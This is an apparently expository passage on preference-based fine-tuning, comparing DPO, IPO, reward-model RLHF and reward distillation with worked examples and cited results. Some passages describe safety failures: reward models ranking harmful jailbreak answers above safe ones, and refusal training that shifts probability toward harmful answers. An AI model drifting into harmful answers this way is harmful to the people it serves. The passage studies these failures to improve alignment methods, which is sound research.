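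An explicit reward model is also easier to extend when one score is not enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response, to represent disagreement among annotators. Annotators had judged half of the pairs of conversations for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the training data did not label which was which. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A model with a range of scores did so on 13.4 per cent when the researchers ranked responses by the bottom of the range, though its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. When they ranked responses by its ordinary scores, the same model did worse than the ordinary reward model,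 at 32.1 per cent, so the improvement came from ranking by the bottom of the range. They did not train a policy on these scores. A policy has only one probability for each response, so it would need an additional output to represent the same disagreement.

Reward models and policies share these failures because both give each response a single score and fit it to pooled choices, so switching between them does not help. The remedies are recording more reliably which annotator made each choice, asking richer questions, or modelling pairs of responses instead of scoring each response separately. The choice between a reward model and a policy matters more when annotators judge parts of a longer task, where a policy suits annotators who judge decisions and a separate reward model suits those who judge results.

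## How each method treats responses that nobody compared

A preference dataset usually contains one verdict on each of its pairs and none on any other. Most of the derivations so far assumed unlimited comparisons, which would reveal how often the annotator prefers each response to every other. With only one verdict per pair, every recorded preference looks certain, and how a method treats responses outside the dataset depends entirely on how the trained network generalises.

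### One verdict per pair

Suppose an annotator compares C with A once and picks C. C's recorded share of wins is 1, although the annotator's probability of picking it is 0.881. No finite gap m between C's reward and A's gives a probability of 1, so the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows. Even five comparisons may not help, because C has a 53 per cent chance of winning them all. If the annotator picks A in the single comparison, which happens about one time in eight, the loss pushes the gap just as far in the wrong direction.

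Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out what this does to the KL penalty. Under DPO, a gap of m between the implicit rewards of C and A means that

π(A)/π(C) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(C)) e^(−m/β) = 2.5 e^(−m/β).

As m grows, this ratio goes to zero for any β. The same happens to every response that lost all its recorded comparisons, which is half of the responses in the dataset if each appears in only one pair.

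β still affects how quickly this happens. For C to become a thousand times as probable as A, m has to reach 0.78 at β = 0.1 and 7.8 at β = 1. By then the record's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31 in the first case and to 0.0004 in the second. A developer who uses a large β and stops early may therefore get a sensible policy. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat early stopping as a restriction on the policy class.

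A reward model trained on the same record has the same loss, so the scores that minimise it are infinite too. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise reward models, which then underfit. Suppose underfitting leaves a gap of 3 between the scores of C and A. The second stage then has a finite reward to optimise, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy. The optimal policy makes C 8 times as probable as A at β = 1, but only about half as probable at β = 10. DPO uses the same network for both the scores and the policy, so it has no separate stage in which underfitting could limit the reward. Azar and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't include a reward model and so don't test it.

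### A bounded target

Azar and colleagues propose to change the objective instead. They consider policies that maximise

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y'))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from the distribution that supplied the dataset's responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), this is the RLHF objective plus a constant. That function has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to it, which is more than the 2.20 gained by going from 0.5 to 0.9.

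Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, so a response's reward is its average win rate, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the annotator in the three-response example always picks the better response and the opponents come from π_ref. The win rates are then 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90 (a response wins half the time against itself). IPO's optimal policy at β = 1 is (0.376, 0.336, 0.288), while DPO's would always answer C.

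IPO needs no reward model either. Its loss for one record is

(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))².

The derivation uses each record twice, once with the winner first and a target of 1/β, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when the difference between the log-ratios is 1/(2β), so every winner's implicit reward should exceed the loser's by exactly one half.

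This protection changes the learned policy even with unlimited data. For a Bradley-Terry annotator, IPO at β = 1 ends at (0.427, 0.317, 0.256), much closer to π_ref than DPO's optimum is. At β = 0.1 it ends at (0.034, 0.176, 0.789), close to DPO's result at β = 0.5. The same β therefore has a different effect in each method, so comparing them at equal β is uninformative.

In a small test, Azar and colleagues gave both methods three responses and one verdict per pair, all consistent with a single order. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. Their example with four responses is less convincing. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO favoured the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time, and DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99 per cent of the time. But if every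 pair appears equally often and training converges, the Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues implies that DPO should also favour the fourth response, which has the highest Borda count (0.69, compared with 0.50 for the first).

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes a peculiarity specific to IPO. If B beat A and C beat B, IPO sets the log-ratios of C and A 1/β apart. Adding a record in which C beat A reduces that distance to 2/(3β), because the target for the new record is only 1/(2β), even though the record should make C's superiority over A more certain.

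Results with language models are mixed. In a small summarisation study, Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss. They attribute this to the logistic loss being nearly flat where gaps are large, so that a policy can be close to the lowest loss and still have a badly wrong gap. But *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports higher length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO than for IPO, with 18.2 against 14.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 15.1 against 11.8 per cent for Mistral-7B.

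### Probability outside the compared pairs

Verdicts on some pairs, however many, provide no information about responses outside those pairs. Suppose that annotators compare B and C many times but never see A, the worst response. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when C's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, which means π(C)/π(B) = (0.2/0.3)e ≈ 1.81. Every policy in the following table has this ratio and therefore the lowest possible loss.

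| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Expected reward | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.638 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 0.500 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.990 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.02 | −0.62 |

The second row is π*, and the last is a policy that almost always gives the worst answer. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that IPO's loss also has infinitely many solutions when one of three responses never appears in the data. Their proof of a unique solution assumes that the data include every response π_ref can produce.

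Online training evaluates the objective on the policy's own samples. A policy that gave A 99 per cent of the time would keep sampling A and be penalized for it, so the RLHF objective distinguishes these four policies. But the objective depends on the reward model's score for A, which comparisons of B with C don't determine either. If the reward model correctly scores B at 1 and C at 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces A 18 per cent of the time when A's score is 0, 62 per cent when it is 2, and 97 per cent when it is 5.

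The penalty gives more protection against responses that π_ref almost never produces, such as gibberish. If π_ref gives a string a probability of one in a billion, the reward model must overrate that string by about 21β before the string becomes roughly as common as an ordinary answer. This requires an enormous error of about 21 at β = 1, but an error of only about 2 at β = 0.1. The protection depends on a bounded reward and a β that is not too small.

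Song and colleagues (2024) formalize this difference in a theorem in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage*. Offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every response a policy in the class might produce, whereas online training with a KL penalty needs data that cover only the responses of policies near the reference policy. Their method keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples, so it requires generating new responses but not comparing them. Agarwal and colleagues say the usual derivation of DPO depends on coverage assumptions that nobody had stated formally. Their error bound for offline methods includes one term for coverage and another for the curvature of the loss.

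Training doesn't necessarily find the bad solutions. DPO starts from the reference policy. If each response has its own adjustable score, comparisons of B and C raise C's score and lower B's by the same amount, but leave A's unchanged. Training then ends at (0.494, 0.180, 0.326), with A almost as common as before. This policy is worse than π* but far from the one in the last row of the table.

Fisch and colleagues analyse the case in which each response appears in only one pair and each pair has one verdict. In this case, the DPO loss approaches its lower limit whenever the total probability of the losing responses goes to zero and each winning response keeps some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the dataset. They note that β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't prevent it. The way a network's parameters link one response to another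 determines which of these policies it reaches.

### When the preferred response becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the losing response's probability shrinks by a larger factor. This isn't always a fault, since B loses a little probability even at the exact optimum for β = 1. How much harm it does depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

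Fisch and colleagues study this in a bag-of-words model, which draws every token independently from the same distribution. Suppose its vocabulary is the five words "the", "answer", "is", "yes" and "no", all equally probable before training. The preferred response is "the answer is yes" and the rejected one is "the answer is no". The first three words occur in both, so their updates cancel. Training raises the logit of "yes" by some amount d, lowers that of "no" by d, and leaves the other three unchanged.

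| d | "the answer is yes" | "the answer is no" | "yes yes yes yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.001% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 0.0005% | less than 0.000001% | 80.6% |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly at first, then falls almost to zero. The loss still improves in every row, because the gap between the implicit rewards is 2βd. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training, and that probability shifts towards responses that repeat whichever token most distinguishes the preferred response. The decline is faster when the two responses are similar, so a developer who stops training early has to choose between damaging the similar pairs and undertraining the others.

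A real language model takes context into account, so it is less likely to write "yes yes yes yes". But its responses share internal features as well as words. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

This can happen in a model with one internal feature. Let each word's logit be the feature multiplied by the word's weight, with weights of 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The feature roughly measures how firmly the model refuses. The logit of "No" minus that of "Never" is −1 times the feature, so training lowers the feature. Lowering it by 1 reduces the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, which improves the margin as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.

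When Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the preference pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations reduced the problem.

Responses also share features in an RLHF policy, so a training step that favours one response can raise the probability of another. If harmful answers become more likely, online training samples them more often, and a reasonably accurate reward model gives them low scores, which pushes their probability back down. Offline DPO's training data doesn't include those answers, so nothing in training corrects the increase.

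### Training the policy to match a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose a method between the two, called reward model distillation. The developer trains an explicit reward model r on the comparisons and uses it to score both responses in each pair. The developer then trains the policy with a squared-error loss, so that the difference between its implicit rewards for the two responses matches the difference between their scores. An RLHF step reduces the same error, but on pairs drawn from the current policy.

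The scores are finite, so the target is finite too, and β again determines how far the policy moves. If the pairs cover every response, the policy that minimizes this loss also maximizes the RLHF objective with the same reward. The scores can come from any model, including one much larger than the policy, and the developer only needs to compute them once.

Distillation still leaves the policy unconstrained on responses outside the pairs, but the pairs no longer need human labels, so a developer could add as many sampled responses as the reward model can score. Fisch and colleagues reused the labelled pairs in their experiments, so they mainly tested whether a finite target helps.

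When several rewards are plausible, they also train the policy to maximise its improvement over π_ref under the least favourable one. They state that the solution is the policy with the smallest forward KL from π_ref among those that are optimal for some reward in the set. This isn't true of every finite set. If two responses are equally probable under π_ref and the rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the solution is π_ref itself, which is optimal for neither reward. It is optimal for their average, so the statement holds in this case if the set also contains averages of its members. In practice, they add a forward KL penalty to the distillation loss, which discourages the policy from dropping responses that π_ref often produces.

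The experiments testing these methods used an "oracle" reward model to label pairs of Reddit summaries and to grade the results. The longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time in the training sets of 30,000 pairs, compared with 61 per cent in the full relabelled data. When it won in half of the training pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO. The best of them used five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won at different rates. When the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the forward KL penalty to ordinary DPO, with no reward model, gave no improvement over distillation.

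The researchers knew that length was the source of bias and built the subsets for the five-model ensemble around it, an advantage that developers often lack. Another ensemble, made of checkpoints from a single reward model's training, brought no improvement.

On a dialogue dataset with no added bias, a Gemini model preferred the DPO policy's answers to the starting policy's 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for single-model distillation and 65.8 per cent for the five-model version. In a direct comparison, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. DPO's infinite target therefore did little visible damage here. In the summary experiments, the researchers had used validation data to choose β and the final checkpoint for each method, and careful selection like this can keep DPO well away from its limit.

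Zhang and colleagues distil choice probabilities instead of scores. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability p of being preferred, their method trains the policy to predict (1 − α)p + α, where α is between 0 and 1. When α = 1, this is DPO. With p = 0.881 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.94, which gives a finite gap of 2.76.

They compared this with iterative DPO, which works much like the online DPO of Swamy and colleagues but samples in three rounds, with eight new responses per prompt. All methods started from the same Pythia 2.8B model and the same 4,700 dialogue prompts, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. The win rates are averages over two sets of opposing responses.

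| Method | Win rate | Gain in true reward | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Distilled scores | 64.6% | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Distilled probabilities | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues call distilled probabilities and iterative DPO comparable, but the difference between them is as large as the one between DPO and distilled probabilities. The table suggests that about half of iterative DPO's advantage over DPO is available from the reward model's probabilities for the existing pairs, and that the other half requires new responses. This split is rough because the methods also use different losses and amounts of training.

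### Judging new responses

If a reward model's scores are useful even on pairs that the policy has already trained on, they must differ from the policy's own implicit reward. Several researchers have directly compared how accurately the two rank responses. An early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found that the two fitted the training data about equally well, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit reward was 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent less accurate at worst.

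Zhang and colleagues trained their explicit and implicit models on the same data, from the same starting checkpoint, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The explicit model's choice probabilities were closer to the true ones. It was also better at picking out the best and worst responses in sets of 2 to 16 new ones.

The result about probabilities is less secure. The printed formula for the implicit model in this comparison leaves out β. If the formula was used as printed after training at β = 0.1, a correct reward gap of 2 would have counted as a gap of 20, and the probabilities would have looked far too extreme. Picking the best and worst responses depends only on their order, so this error couldn't affect it. The comparison also uses the same learning rate for both models, which may not suit both equally well.

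Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the way each model computes its score. The explanation is clearest if training changes only the last layer. An explicit reward model multiplies an internal representation of the whole response, h(y), by a vector of weights. One training step on a pair changes the score of a new response y in proportion to

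h(y) · (h(y_w) − h(y_l)).

A new response with a representation like the winner's therefore gains almost as much as the winner, whatever words it uses. The implicit model's last layer, however, has separate weights for every token. Suppose the responses are single, equally probable words after the same prompt, and "good" beat "bad". The step raises the log probability of "good", lowers that of "bad" by the same amount, and leaves "fine" and "awful" unchanged, so it doesn't affect how the implicit model ranks those last two. An explicit model whose representations place "fine" near "good" and "awful" near "bad" will already score "fine" above "awful".

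Real training also changes the layers below, so an implicit model does learn something about synonyms. But Razin, Lin and colleagues found that implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues than explicit ones do, and often generalise worse when the wording changes, for example in paraphrased responses. They also argue that the difficulty of producing good responses doesn't explain the gap, because an implicit reward model in their experiments learned to recognise valid solutions to a graph problem without becoming able to generate them.

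In a randomisation test, Zhang and colleagues flipped preference labels at random, so that a model could fit them only by memorising individual records. With the same backbone and optimisation, the implicit model memorised all the labels, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. They link this difference to the size of the last layer. With 2,560 internal features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model's output layer has 128 million weights, while a reward head has only 2,560.

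This supports Azar and colleagues' claim that reward models underfit near-certain labels, since a model that can't memorise a random verdict won't drive its gap to infinity. It doesn't show that the explicit architecture can't memorise, because large networks can usually fit random labels if all their layers are trainable and training lasts long enough. The result may instead describe how fast each model learns under one set of training choices. Zhang and colleagues also give an error bound that grows with the number of functions a model can express. But a looser upper bound doesn't prove a larger error, and they present the bound as a guide to scaling rather than a precise guarantee.

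Zhou and Li (2026) tested finished models on *RMGAP*, a benchmark of 1,097 cases. Each case has four responses to the same request, written in different styles, and four prompts, each making a different response the most suitable. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a prompt about drafting court documents, and a chatty explanation suits one about a workshop for teenagers. Language models wrote the prompts and responses. Random guessing would score 50 per cent when choosing between two responses and 25 per cent when picking the best of four.

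| Judge | Type of reward | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Tulu models, because they share a backbone, while the other rows differ in both data and base model. The explicit model leads by 7.3 points on pairs and 8.2 on the best of four. But the two may have been trained differently or on different preference data, so this comparison isolates the type of reward less well than the one by Zhang and colleagues.

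### Where implicit rewards match or beat explicit ones

In the same benchmark, both DPO models beat RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model whose scores are so close to guessing that it may not have suited the format. The explicit models in the table differ from each other by 20 points, far more than the two Tulu models do, so we can tell little about a reward's quality just from knowing that it is explicit. Zhou and Li also scored responses by the log probabilities that an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assigned to their tokens, with the most weight on the earliest ones. This method used no reward head or reference policy but still reached 61.3 per cent on pairs. On safety prompts it reached 68.9 per cent, against 63.9 per cent for the explicit Tulu model.

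Razin, Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did about as well as explicit ones, or better, when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. This fits their explanation, which concerns changes in wording rather than subject. One kind of reward can therefore do better on a test of paraphrases and the other on a test of new subjects.

Relying on an explicit reward model is riskier when the labels are poor. Zhang and colleagues repeated their controlled experiment after flipping a share of the verdicts:

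| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 45 per cent of verdicts flipped, iterative DPO did far worse than ordinary DPO, and its true reward ended 1.50 below the starting model's. That much noise makes a true reward gap of 2 look like a gap of 0.15, so the reward model learns very little about quality. Iterative DPO then treats the highest-scoring response as certainly better than the lowest-scoring one, even when the scores are wrong. Distilling the reward model's probabilities does less harm because a reward model that has learned little can give probabilities near one half.
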